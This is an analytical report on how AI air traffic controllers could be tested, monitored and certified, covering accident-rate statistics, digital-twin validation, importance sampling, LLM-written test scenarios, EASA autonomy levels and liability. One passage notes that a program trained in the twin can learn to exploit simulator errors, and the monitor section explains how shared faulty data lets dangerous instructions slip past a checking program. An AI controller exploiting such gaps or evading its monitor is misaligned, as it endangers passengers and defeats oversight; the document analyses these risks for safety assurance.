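Suppose a control unit lists 100 hazards and gives each an equal share of the permitted accident rate. Each may cause 1.55 × 10⁻¹⁰ accidents per flight hour. If an aircraft loses its radio once in 100,000 flight hours (an invented figure), at most 1 in 65,000 of those failures may end in an accident. A provider that cannot achieve this can make radio failures rarer, or give this hazard a larger share and the others smaller ones, but it cannot count on TCAS to make up the difference.

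The method depends on the list being complete. A hazard that nobody thought of gets no share of the target, but it still adds to the real risk.

### Why trials cannot prove it

If accidents happen at random at a rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). After n hours without an accident, testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would have made this outcome less than 5% likely. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, the highest rate they cannot rule out is

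λ = 3/n.

To show that a program causes no more than one accident in 100 million flight hours, testers need 300 million flight hours without an accident. A single accident raises the requirement to about 474 million. The table shows how long it would take to accumulate 300 million flight hours, assuming a sector has 15 aircraft in it day and night and an average flight lasts about an hour and a half.

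| Source of the hours | Flight hours a year | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| One live sector | 131,000 | 2,300 years |
| All European traffic | 16.5 million | 18 years |
| One simulated sector at 50 times real time | 6.6 million | 46 years |
| 1,000 such simulations in parallel | 6.6 billion | 17 days |

Live operation would expose passengers to an unproven program for the whole period. The hours also apply to only one version of the program, so a change as large as the revision of Hawk between its two exams would restart the count.

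The test is hard even for a good program. If a program's true rate is exactly one accident in 100 million hours, it has only a 5% chance of completing 300 million hours without an accident. A program ten times safer would pass 74% of the time.

A provider could complete the simulated hours in the last row of the table by renting 1,000 computers for a few weeks, but those hours would be evidence only about the dangers included in the simulation. If the simulated radios never fail, 300 million hours give no information about radio failures.

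### How researchers check the digital twin

Project Bluebird's researchers are assembling an assurance case for their digital twin of London's en route airspace. This is a structured argument in which evidence supports specific claims, and those claims together support a general one. Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, chose the general claim that the twin is accurate and realistic enough for training and testing AI controllers. Their argument has four parts:

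1. The stored radar, clearance and weather data match what really happened.
2. The twin replays those data without distorting them.
3. The flight paths it predicts match the replay.
4. Its connection to the AI controllers passes on complete information in time.

Each part is checked against the one before it, so the later checks can miss a mistake in the stored data. For example, NATS's records often show "descend now" where the controller said "descend when ready". A simulated aircraft would then start down while the real one was still level. The researchers correct such entries by using the radar data to measure how long the pilot waited.

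Pepper and colleagues published results for two of the checks. One used the 31 practice exercises from NATS's training college. Trainee controllers had worked through each exercise 32 times on the college's simulator. The researchers issued the same clearances at the same moments in the twin, and every six seconds measured how far each aircraft was from its counterpart in the simulator. College instructors had suggested that errors below 2.5 nautical miles horizontally and 5 flight levels (500 feet) vertically would hardly affect the conflicts in an exercise. The average error was well below both thresholds in all 31 exercises.

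This is good evidence that the trainee exam was a fairly faithful copy of the human one, but weak evidence about real aircraft, because it compares one simulator with another. The thresholds are also loose, at half the separation minimum. With errors of 2.5 miles each in opposite directions, two aircraft that passed 5 miles apart in one simulator could collide in the other. The average errors were much smaller, but an average can hide a few large ones.

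The other check used a week of real traffic from July 2019. For descending Boeing 737-800s, the most common type in the sector group, the twin's average error was 17 knots in airspeed and 566 feet a minute in rate of descent, compared with 23 knots and 1,009 feet a minute for BADA, the industry's standard performance model. Even so, an error of 566 feet a minute lasting two minutes would put the twin's predicted altitude off by more than the vertical separation minimum.

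A simulator for safety tests must also reproduce the spread of real behaviour, including unusually slow descents. Keane and colleagues compared how long real 737-800s and those simulated by their digital twin took to reach the bottom of their descent. The share of aircraft that had reached it by a given time differed by up to 16 percentage points. They have not set a limit for how large this difference can be, and do not yet claim to have shown that the twin is good enough for its purpose.

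### Why a match on routine traffic says little about emergencies

Keane and colleagues deliberately excluded aircraft in an emergency from the twin's data. They also trained its descent model only on aircraft descending at 500 feet a minute or more. An airliner that has lost an engine and is sinking slowly therefore falls outside the training data, and one that dives after losing cabin pressure may too.

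The published averages would barely change even if the twin were very inaccurate in emergencies. If 1 flight in 10,000 had an emergency, and the twin's error on those flights were 100 times its usual error, the overall average error would rise by only about 1%.

The researchers propose that the twin should detect when live traffic has moved outside the range of its data and warn the AI controller, which could then hand over to a person. This is sensible, since a prediction that looks normal but is wrong could be worse than none. But the AI controller would then lose its means of testing a plan just as an emergency begins.

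A program that learns inside the twin can learn to exploit the simulator's errors, for instance by relying on climbs that real aircraft cannot manage. Keane and colleagues assume that engineers can assure the twin and the AI controller separately, but acknowledge that the two together may behave in ways that neither does alone.

### Making rare events common

Testers do not have to wait for a simulated radio to fail. They can make one fail in every run and correct for this afterwards. With this method, called importance sampling, the estimated risk per run is

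risk = (1/N) × Σ p(x)/q(x),

where N is the number of runs and the sum covers only the runs that end in an accident. For each of those, p(x) is the probability of its conditions in real life and q(x) their probability in the test. If very slow climbs make up 1% of real climbs and 50% of simulated ones, an accident that involves one counts as 0.02 of an accident.

In the earlier example, at most 1 in 65,000 radio failures was allowed to end in an accident. By the 3/n rule, showing that the system meets this limit takes about 194,000 simulated failures with no accident. If each run covers 15 minutes in one sector, the runs would take 40 days on a single copy of the simulator. Waiting for that many failures to happen by chance would take 19 billion flight hours.

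The risk estimate is accurate only if the values of p(x) are. If radios fail ten times as often as the testers believe, the true risk from radio failures is ten times their estimate. The probability of a combination of events is harder to estimate. A thunderstorm can knock out a radio and crowd the sector at the same time, so testers cannot just multiply the separate probabilities. The estimate also leaves out the risk from any event that the testers did not include.

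### Scenarios written by language models

People currently write most test scenarios by hand, which limits their number and variety. *AirTrafficGen* (Gould, De Ath and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to write them instead. The software turns a sector's routes into a network of points 20 nautical miles apart. A model takes this network and a request in plain English, then returns a list of aircraft with a starting time, route and speed for each. Because the aircraft move from point to point in fixed steps, a simple program can count how many pairs come close.

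In one test, the models had to place up to 30 aircraft so that no pair came within about 20 miles. Random placement of 30 aircraft produced 28 close pairs on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged about one, and GPT-5 produced none at any level of traffic. When asked to place ten aircraft with a specific number of close pairs, between one and five, GPT-5 did well, but most of the 14 models struggled to beat random placement. All the experiments together cost less than $150.

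The models could also make an existing scenario harder. In one case, a controller could have solved a conflict by climbing an aircraft to 28,000 feet. When asked to increase the difficulty, the model added another aircraft whose levels blocked that solution. A good examiner would do the same, and newer models can probably do it more reliably.

Gould and colleagues left unexpected events for later work, so their scenarios test ordinary conflicts. Adding emergencies would make the automatic check less useful because it only counts close pairs, and controllers would have to judge whether, for example, a crew with smoke on board is behaving realistically. Generated scenarios are good for finding faults but cannot give a failure rate. The 3/n rule requires n to be a random sample of what will happen in service, and nobody knows how often the difficult cases a model produces on request would occur.

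### Proofs of limited properties

Formal proof works best for narrow statements, such as those engineers proved about collision avoidance networks. Another narrow statement is that aircraft in Mallard's two outer lanes stay at least 5 miles apart. This follows from the geometry of the lanes, but the guarantee no longer applies once a crew leaves its lane to avoid a storm.

Some properties are easy to prove, but a provider learns little from the proof. For example, Kent and colleagues can guarantee that Mallard's search for a plan will end, because the search has a limited depth and a finite list of strategies. This does not guarantee that the search will end in time or find a safe plan.

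Pepper and colleagues think formal methods and generated scenarios are not enough, even together, because neither captures the judgements that trained controllers make. They want qualified controllers to watch and question the programs as well. This adds the judgement that the automated methods lack, but a few hours of observation will seldom include a rare failure.

### What a shadow trial would add

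Live data in a shadow trial would contain gaps and delays that a cleaned-up recording leaves out. Keane and colleagues write that, unlike in their usual tests, the program would have to use weather forecasts instead of measurements made afterwards, and the digital twin would need to warn when its data were getting old. A trial would also show whether the program keeps up with busy traffic.

Testing the program alongside a human controller would reveal very little about rare dangers. At Europe's 2024 rate, one busy sector would have a severe en route incident less than once a year, and the pilots would be following the controller's instructions, not the program's.

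### A monitor that can overrule the program

Another approach is to accept that the program will sometimes be wrong and to have a second, simpler program check it. Such a monitor could examine each instruction before it goes out:

1. It confirms that the instruction is for an aircraft in the sector and that the aircraft can carry it out.
2. It compares the instruction with every clearance still in force, including clearances to land on or cross a runway.
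3. It projects the aircraft's path at the slowest and fastest plausible climb rates, and checks that no pair would come too close in the next five minutes without further instructions.
4. If the instruction fails a check, it blocks it, sends a safe alternative if one is necessary and alerts a person.

The monitor can prevent a conflict by blocking an instruction that would climb a level aircraft into another's path. But if two aircraft are already converging, blocking an instruction leaves them converging. The monitor therefore needs its own short list of manoeuvres, such as stopping a climb, and must compare each with doing nothing. It must also run when the program issues no instruction, since the program may have missed a conflict. In some emergencies every option breaks the separation minimum, and a monitor that blocked every unsafe instruction would then block the least bad one.

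A monitor greatly reduces the testing needed. Suppose the program gives an instruction that would cause an accident once in 100,000 flight hours, and the monitor misses 1 in 1,000 of those instructions. If the two fail independently, a dangerous instruction gets through once every 100 million flight hours. Testers can show the program's rate with 300,000 flight hours, which is 17 days of simulation on one copy. They can show the monitor's rate by checking that it stops all of 3,000 dangerous instructions.

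Independence is the weak point. If 1% of the program's dangerous instructions come from faulty data that the monitor also uses, the monitor will approve those too. The combined rate becomes

10⁻⁵ × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁷,

or one in about 9 million hours, 11 times worse than before. The test with 3,000 dangerous instructions would not reveal this, because the testers would have fed the monitor correct data.

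It is hard to keep the program and the monitor from relying on the same data. NATS's tracking system combines several kinds of radar and the aircraft's own broadcasts into a single track for each aircraft. If the program and the monitor both use that track, an error in it affects both. The monitor could instead use one of the original sources and require wider spacing whenever that source and the track differ. This works less well for height, because radar replies and broadcasts both normally relay the aircraft's own altimeter reading, so a faulty altimeter would make both wrong by the same amount.

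A human supervisor can have the same blind spot. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* is a case study of a possible future trial over London, in which a learned program recommends clearances and a controller decides whether to issue them. According to the study, a radar gap or an outdated flight plan could make the recommendations unreliable without any obvious sign to the program or the controller. The study also raises the possibility that designers give too little weight to a rare danger when they set the program's training rewards. The program would then make the same mistake every time, and a monitor would catch it only if the people who wrote the monitor had thought of that danger.

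### A safety case for a lost radio

A safety case combines these kinds of evidence into one argument. The sketch below covers only the claim that if an aircraft in the sector loses its radio, the program will keep it separated from all other traffic until it leaves the sector.

| Step in the argument | Possible evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The program notices the failure within a minute | Simulated calls that get no reply; the transponder code for radio failure | The crew may not know that the radio has failed |
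| Current clearances keep every pair apart for 15 minutes | A simulation without further instructions before each clearance | The simulated climb rates or winds may be wrong |
| The silent aircraft follows its last clearance and the published rules | The rules; recordings of past failures | The crew may turn back, divert or be unconscious |
| The program moves other traffic out of the way | Simulated failures in heavy traffic | A fault on the ground may silence every aircraft |
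| The next sector is ready for the aircraft | Tests of a message that requires a reply | The controller there may be too busy to act |

Mallard already covers the second step by simulating what happens if aircraft receive no further instructions. Because the simulation assumes this for every aircraft at once, it also offers some protection against a fault on the ground. NATS's training exercises record events such as radio failures and could provide an early test of the fourth step.

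The third step is the weakest because it depends on what the crew will do. Mallard's simulation assumes that an aircraft that loses radio contact stays on its route and in its lane. Kent and colleagues argue that this is safer than leaving an aircraft on a heading, which could take it out of the sector or towards other traffic. Their argument holds if the radio is the crew's only problem, but an electrical fire can also disable the radio, and a crew dealing with a fire will head for the nearest runway.

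A simulation in which every crew follows the rules will not reveal the danger from crews that don't. Suppose the program passes all 194,000 simulated radio failures, but 1 real crew in 1,000 does something the simulation left out, and 1 in 20 of those cases ends in a collision. That is 5 accidents per 100,000 failures, more than three times the limit. Showing from past records that such crews are rare enough to meet the limit would take about 9,700 failures in which every crew followed the rules, or nearly 60 years of European traffic at the assumed failure rate.

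Making the unexpected behaviour less dangerous would be more practical. The program could keep traffic clear of the route to the nearest suitable airport as well as the planned route. If that cut the proportion of unpredictable crews who collide with another aircraft from 1 in 20 to 1 in 100, the risk would fall below the limit. However, it would delay other flights whenever a radio failed.

### Perfection, the target or the human record

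Testing can't demonstrate perfection, because the 3/n bound shrinks as the hours accumulate but never reaches zero. Perfection can still be the pass mark in a fixed set of exercises. Keane and colleagues expect an AI controller to maintain separation at all times in their tests, and to match experienced controllers on other measures. Requiring separation at all times may be too strict in an emergency. When an airliner dives through five occupied levels, the program should be judged on whether it did as well as anyone could have.

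The numerical target is achievable in principle, and a provider can add up the estimated risks from all the hazards and compare the total with it. The target is a minimum, since EUROCONTROL also requires providers to improve safety further whenever that is reasonable. But the total depends on estimates like those for the lost radio, and some of these rest mainly on expert judgement.

It can be harder to prove that a program matches the human record, even though that standard sounds more modest. Airliners now have about one mid-air collision in 650 million flight hours. Showing that a program did no worse would take nearly 2 billion hours without a collision, or almost 120 years of European traffic. The human record also depends on pilots and collision avoidance equipment, so it does not measure controllers alone.

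Severe incidents are common enough to compare a program's rate directly with the existing one. Europe had about six severe en route incidents per million flight hours in 2024, so 500,000 hours without one would show that a program was no worse. A single busy sector would take nearly four years to accumulate that many flight hours. The comparison can mislead if the program's incidents differ in kind. A program with half as many severe incidents would still cause more accidents if each was three times as likely to end in a collision.

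Totals can also hide poor performance in emergencies. A program that prevented all 50 of Europe's blind-spot incidents in 2024 but doubled the other 47 would have 94 severe en route incidents, slightly fewer than the human total of 97. Passengers on an aircraft with an engine failure would be worse off. A better standard would require the whole system to meet the target, and the program to do at least as well as controllers in each kind of event it handles. Controllers would continue to handle any kind of event in which the program did worse.

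For emergencies, testers could give controllers and the program the same simulated cases and have instructors grade the results without knowing who was in control. If one handled 90% of the cases well and the other 95%, testers would need about 430 cases each for a good chance of detecting the difference, and they would have to set up most of them by hand. The comparison would probably favour the humans, because controllers in a simulator expect something to go wrong, whereas a real emergency may come after years of quiet shifts.

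## Certification rules for learning systems in air traffic control

Aviation authorities have an established way to approve the software that controllers use. It works for programs that engineers write line by line, but one of its main steps fails for a model that learns its behaviour from training data. Europe, the United States and Britain are working on a replacement. Europe has gone furthest, with a formal proposal, but had not turned it into binding rules by September 2026.

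### How authorities approve ordinary ground software

The usual standard for ground systems is DO-278A, from the American standards body RTCA. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the same text as ED-109A. For a conflict alert, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. Engineers analyse the hazards. An alarm that stays silent is worse than a false one, because a collision could follow if the controller has also missed the conflict.
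2. The worst credible consequence sets an assurance level, from AL1, the strictest, to AL6, which requires nothing. Other safeguards count, so an alarm that backs up a controller can have a lower level than software whose failure leads straight to a collision.
3. Engineers write requirements, such as "sound the alarm if two aircraft will pass within 5 miles in the next two minutes". They break these down into detailed ones, such as the formula for the time of closest approach.
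4. Programmers write code for each detailed requirement and record which lines serve which requirement. They have to remove or justify any code that serves none.
5. Testers check every requirement. At the three strictest levels they also measure how much of the code the tests exercised. At AL3 the tests must run every statement, and at AL2 they must also produce both outcomes of every yes-or-no decision.

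An assurance level specifies how much checking the developers must do, rather than a failure rate. The theory is that more checking leaves fewer mistakes in the code.

Under EU rules adopted in 2023, EASA certifies new equipment that helps keep aircraft apart. The provider that installs it must also satisfy its supervising authority that the change is safe.

### The step that fails for a trained model

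Suppose a supplier wants the conflict alert to predict climbs with a neural network instead of straight-line extrapolation. The hazards are the same, and engineers can still write a top-level requirement, for example that the height predicted two minutes ahead must be within 500 feet of the actual height on 99% of climbs.

The process fails when they try to break that requirement down. The network may contain 100,000 numbers set in training, and nobody can write a requirement explaining why one of them is 0.37 rather than 0.41. The code itself is a short loop of multiplications and additions. Programmers can trace the loop to a requirement to "run the network", and a handful of test flights will execute every line. The coverage score is then perfect, but it doesn't measure whether the network's output is correct for a heavy jet on a hot day.

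A joint committee of EUROCAE and the engineering standards body SAE International looked for problems in the existing airborne and ground standards. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International), concluded that developers could not reliably use those standards for AI. EASA (2026) gave the same reason for this in a September paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, writing that the flow-down of requirements may not fully describe a learned system's behaviour, which depends on the data and the learning process.

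The difficulty comes from how a program works, not how much authority it has. The developers of Hawk, which follows hand-written rules, could in principle trace every rule to a requirement, even if it controlled a sector alone. A small network that only estimates climb rates cannot pass the same check. TCAS went through the ordinary process even though it gives orders that no controller reviews. Traceable code can still be unsafe if the requirements leave out a situation that arises.

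### EASA's levels of AI

EASA classifies AI systems by how much of the decision a person hands over to them. The sublevels below come from mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog post that summarises a draft EASA published in June 2026. The examples are illustrative.

| Level | Division of work | Example in air traffic control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The AI analyses information in the background | Cleaning up recorded radar data |
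| 1A | The AI sharpens what a person perceives | A conflict alert with a learned component |
| 1B | The AI helps a person choose | An adviser that suggests clearances |
| 2A | The AI carries out actions towards the person's goal, and the person can override it | Sending routine frequency changes |
| 2B | The AI and the person share goals and work as a team | Controlling part of a sector's traffic under supervision |
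| 3A | The AI has full authority, and a person at a distance can step in when alerted | Running a sector that a remote controller can take over |
| 3B | The AI has full authority, and no person is involved | Running a sector alone |

A system that handles emergencies without consulting anyone is Level 3. It is 3A if it can call a remote controller and 3B if it can't.

A developer might try to stay at Level 2 by seating a supervisor beside the program. Level 2 requires that the supervisor be able to override the AI at any moment, but an urgent instruction may leave no time for that. EASA wants authorities to check whether the human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations, and warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". On that reading, the same program could be at Level 2 in routine traffic and at Level 3 in the last 15 seconds before a collision, so an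 honest developer would have to classify it as Level 3.

### What replaces the missing requirements

EASA's approach to certifying learning systems is "learning assurance", which moves much of the checking from the code to the training data. Its first guidance covered only systems that assist people (Aviation Today, 2021). Ordinary software development follows a V, with requirements down one side and tests up the other. According to mefby, the latest draft describes a W for learning systems. One V covers the data and the model, and the other covers the code that runs the model, where the ordinary methods apply again.

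The developer first states the operating domain, the conditions in which the system is supposed to work. For the climb predictor, the domain could cover 10 aircraft types, 5 weight bands, 8 height bands and 4 temperature bands, which make 1,600 combinations. The data must be correct, complete (covering every part of the domain) and representative (matching how often each part occurs in service).

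Completeness requires a lot of data. Showing that large errors affect fewer than 1% of climbs takes about 300 climbs without a large error, and showing this for every combination takes 480,000. NATS has ten million flight records, but real traffic is spread unevenly across the combinations. A combination that occurs once in a million climbs would appear only about ten times in those records.

Emergencies make it harder for data to be both complete and representative. If the developer adds thousands of simulated engine failures to make the data complete, the data are no longer representative. The developer can keep a separate dataset for each requirement, or leave engine failures out of the system's operating domain and have it hand over control when one occurs. With the second option, the certificate could be sound but not cover the events that most need a good controller.

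EASA also asks for two kinds of explanation. Engineers and accident investigators need technical detail about how the model reached its output. The person using the system needs the right amount of information at the right moment, such as "climb blocked, traffic 1,000 feet above". When the program has to act within seconds, nobody has time to read even a message that short before the instruction goes out, so the explanation mainly helps whoever takes over afterwards.

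The June draft describes two forms of oversight for Level 3. Either a remote person intervenes when the system raises an alert, or a separate automatic system monitors it in place of a person. This automatic monitor resembles the one in the previous part and is just as vulnerable to faulty data shared with the system it checks.

### Where the European rules stand

EASA has two texts in progress with different legal weight. The first, a series of concept papers, is guidance. Issue 02, from March 2024, covers Levels 1 and 2. EASA writes that it is not yet "definitive or detailed guidance", although applicants can use it to prepare for an approval. Proposed Issue 03 adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning, and was open for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

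The other text, NPA 2025-07, is a formal rulemaking proposal dated 10 November 2025. It covers data-driven systems at Levels 1 and 2, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, from the drone pilots' blog 120magl, says the proposal excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic and systems that keep learning in service. The post gives the proposal's assurance levels as AL2 to AL6, which leaves out the strictest level.

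Comments on the first proposal closed in March, and EASA had not yet published its responses in September (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to each area of aviation. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, EASA's terms of reference for the work, lists the regulations on air traffic service providers and ground equipment among those EASA may amend. Until those amendments are made, suppliers have a draft general framework but no final text for control-room equipment.

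EASA originally planned to issue final rules by 2026 for Levels 1 and 2 and by 2028 for Level 3, according to Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility*. The first date has almost certainly slipped. In the same early plan, EASA expected fully autonomous airliners by 2035. In the later version, described in *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (Weitering, 2024), it expects them around 2050.

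No current European certification route is designed for a machine-learning system that controls air traffic on its own. The proposal goes only as far as Level 2, and the draft that discusses Level 3 is not binding. EASA can set special conditions for a single project, and has used its concept papers in that way, but in its 2023 roadmap it treated the approval of advanced automation as an open question.

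### The industry standard

Regulators usually set objectives and accept an industry standard as one way to meet them. The planned standard for machine learning is ARP6983, which EUROCAE will publish as ED-324. The joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, created in 2019, released a draft for comment in August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). The two organizations' slides from the same month, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), give June 2026 as the target for publication, but it is unclear whether the committee met it.

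Even when finished, the standard would not fully cover reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. EUROCAE planned a separate analysis of the gaps, with a target date of June 2027. Programs that learn to control traffic this way would therefore have to wait longer for applicable rules than a climb predictor trained on recorded flights.

### The United States and Britain

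The FAA set out its approach in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in July 2024. Unmanned Airspace's *FAA's initial roadmap for AI safety assurance* reports that the FAA acknowledged that aviation lacks a method for assuring AI. The roadmap has seven principles and no dates. One principle separates frozen AI, which the FAA calls "learned", from "learning" AI. Another, as The Air Current summarizes it, is to treat AI as a tool and not as a human.

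The FAA wants applicants to disclose their use of AI early and expects to be directly involved in such projects because they are novel, according to Urban Air Mobility News. This case-by-case approach can approve a good system without waiting for new rules, but it gives developers little idea of what evidence will be enough. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) evaluates ways to verify learned systems on aircraft rather than in control rooms.

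Certification is further complicated in American air traffic control because the FAA would be approving software for its own use. The FAA is part of the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026), which issued a policy in August on the AI its own staff use. The policy's high-level directives cannot take the place of a software standard. SMART has not forced the FAA to decide how to approve such software, since the FAA has stressed that SMART cannot replace controllers, as Bollero (2026) noted in *EEUU aplica IA a la gestión del tráfico aéreo*.

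The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) applies its existing rules to AI through "outcome-based regulation", under which applicants must show that the result is safe but may choose how. Its strategy reserves 2026 to 2028 for reviews and for preparing new rulemaking. In principle, this is the most open of the three systems to an unusual design, but applicants still have to prove the outcome, which is the hardest part for rare emergencies. A 2026 instrument from the Department for Transport would let the CAA grant exemptions from safety requirements in more circumstances, such as testing new types of aircraft. Exemptions might make trials easier, but they don't show that a system is safe in rare emergencies.

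### How the EU AI Act applies

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, mostly leaves aviation to aviation law. Its list of high-risk uses in critical infrastructure includes software for managing road traffic but not air traffic. Article 108 instead requires the EU to take the Act's high-risk requirements "into account" when it writes aviation safety rules for AI, including rules for aircraft and air traffic services. The requirements cover risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to Article 108.

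An AI Act amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay has little effect on air traffic control, because those duties apply there through EASA's rules, which have their own timetable.

### Three products under these rules

A conflict alert with a learned component has the clearest path to approval. It would be at Level 1A, and one of the worked examples in EASA's Issue 02 is a model that predicts climb and descent rates. The supplier can make approval easier by running the old straight-line alert alongside the new one and sounding the alarm if either detects a conflict. The learned part can then add alarms but never suppress one, so its worst failure is a nuisance alarm. However, this setup keeps all the old alert's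 false alarms, and reducing those would be a main reason for buying the new one.

**An adviser that suggests clearances** is Level 1B, and the European proposal covers it unless its failure could be catastrophic. That depends on how often the safety assessment assumes controllers will catch bad advice. Suppose 1 suggestion in 10,000 is dangerous. If controllers catch 99% of those, 1 suggestion in a million leads to a dangerous instruction. If they come to trust the adviser and catch only half, the rate is 1 in 20,000, which is 50 times higher. An assurance level based on the first figure would then be too low. The provider would need to measure the catch rate with its own controllers and keep measuring it after the adviser enters service. *Guidelines on Decision Intelligence in Air Traffic Management*, from the European research project SafeOPS, compares the project's work on decision support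 for controllers with EASA's guidance and ends with a list of open tasks.

A learned controller that acts alone is at Level 3 and could cause a collision, so both limits of the European proposal exclude it. Software approval would not be enough anyway, because EU law requires air traffic controllers to hold a licence, and only people can get one. A provider could get closer to such a controller by dividing the work between two programs. A learned program would plan routine traffic under supervision, and a separate program with hand-written rules would give the few urgent instructions, such as "stop climb". Engineers could put the second program through DO-278A at a strict level. In safety assessments, a component can normally have a lower level if an independent one protects against its failures, so this division could also ease the requirements for the learned planner. It would not cover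 an emergency that needs an original plan, such as an aircraft on fire.

### Who answers for a wrong instruction

When a human controller makes a fatal mistake, the employer or the state usually pays compensation. The US government admitted liability in December 2025 for the collision near Reagan National, partly because of the controller's actions. Individuals can also be prosecuted. In 2007, a Swiss court convicted four employees of the control company Skyguide of negligent homicide over the Überlingen collision. Three were managers who had tolerated the practice of leaving one controller in charge at night.

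That case is probably the best guide to how a court would treat an automated sector. With no controller to blame, the court would look at who chose the program, who set its limits and who ignored warnings about it. Victims would still sue the provider first. In the United States, they can sue the government over a controller's carelessness but not over policy choices, and the government could argue that deploying a program was a policy choice.

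The supplier could be liable too. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured passenger does not have to prove negligence, and a court can presume a defect if the technology makes one too hard to prove. But in most cases a supplier can escape liability by showing that no one could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. That defence might succeed for a learned model that passed every available test.

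When a system only alerts or advises, the controller who gives the instruction stays responsible, which is fair only if the controller had time to judge the advice. EASA has not settled who is responsible under advanced automation. Its September paper lists "Who remains responsible for the decision or action" among the questions authorities should put to applicants. The World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026) raises the same question about air taxis and argues that certifying the machine is not enough, because someone must also define the authority under which it operates. For a control room, the practical course is to name the responsible organisation in the approval.

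### Too strict or too lax

One complaint about rules like these is that delay also causes deaths. Certification has traditionally considered the harm a system could do when it fails, but not the accidents it prevents. Europe had 50 severe blind-spot incidents en route in 2024. If a clearance checker prevented half of them, a three-year wait for approval would, at that rate, allow about 75 preventable incidents.

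That example is weaker than it looks, because a checker that compares each new clearance with those in force needs no learning. Where controllers already type clearances into the system, ordinary software could make the comparison under the existing standard. The complaint is stronger for a tower like LaGuardia's, where the controller speaks the clearance and the checker needs speech recognition, which is a learned component. EASA's June draft offers a partial remedy called "net safety benefit". A system shown to make operations safer could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, unless its failure could be catastrophic.

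The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, considers systems whose reasoning nobody can inspect unsuitable for aviation, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. *AI Must Support, Not Replace* (de Vos, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the association joined the international pilots' federation in insisting that AI must support human decisions, not replace them. The unions have jobs to protect, but their technical worry is reasonable. EASA accepts that nobody can check everything a learned system might do, and aims to limit the uncertainty rather than remove it.

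The exclusions in the European proposal address much of this by keeping learned systems out of the most dangerous functions for now. The net-benefit rule is more open to abuse. An applicant could show a benefit on ordinary traffic, where data are plentiful, and receive a lower assurance level for a system that performs worse in emergencies. The June draft would also let developers gather service experience in "shadow operations", which have the same bias towards quiet days. One question in EASA's September paper is whether validation evidence covers "normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions". Requiring that coverage before any reduction in assurance level, with separate results for each kind of emergency, would solve most of this problem.
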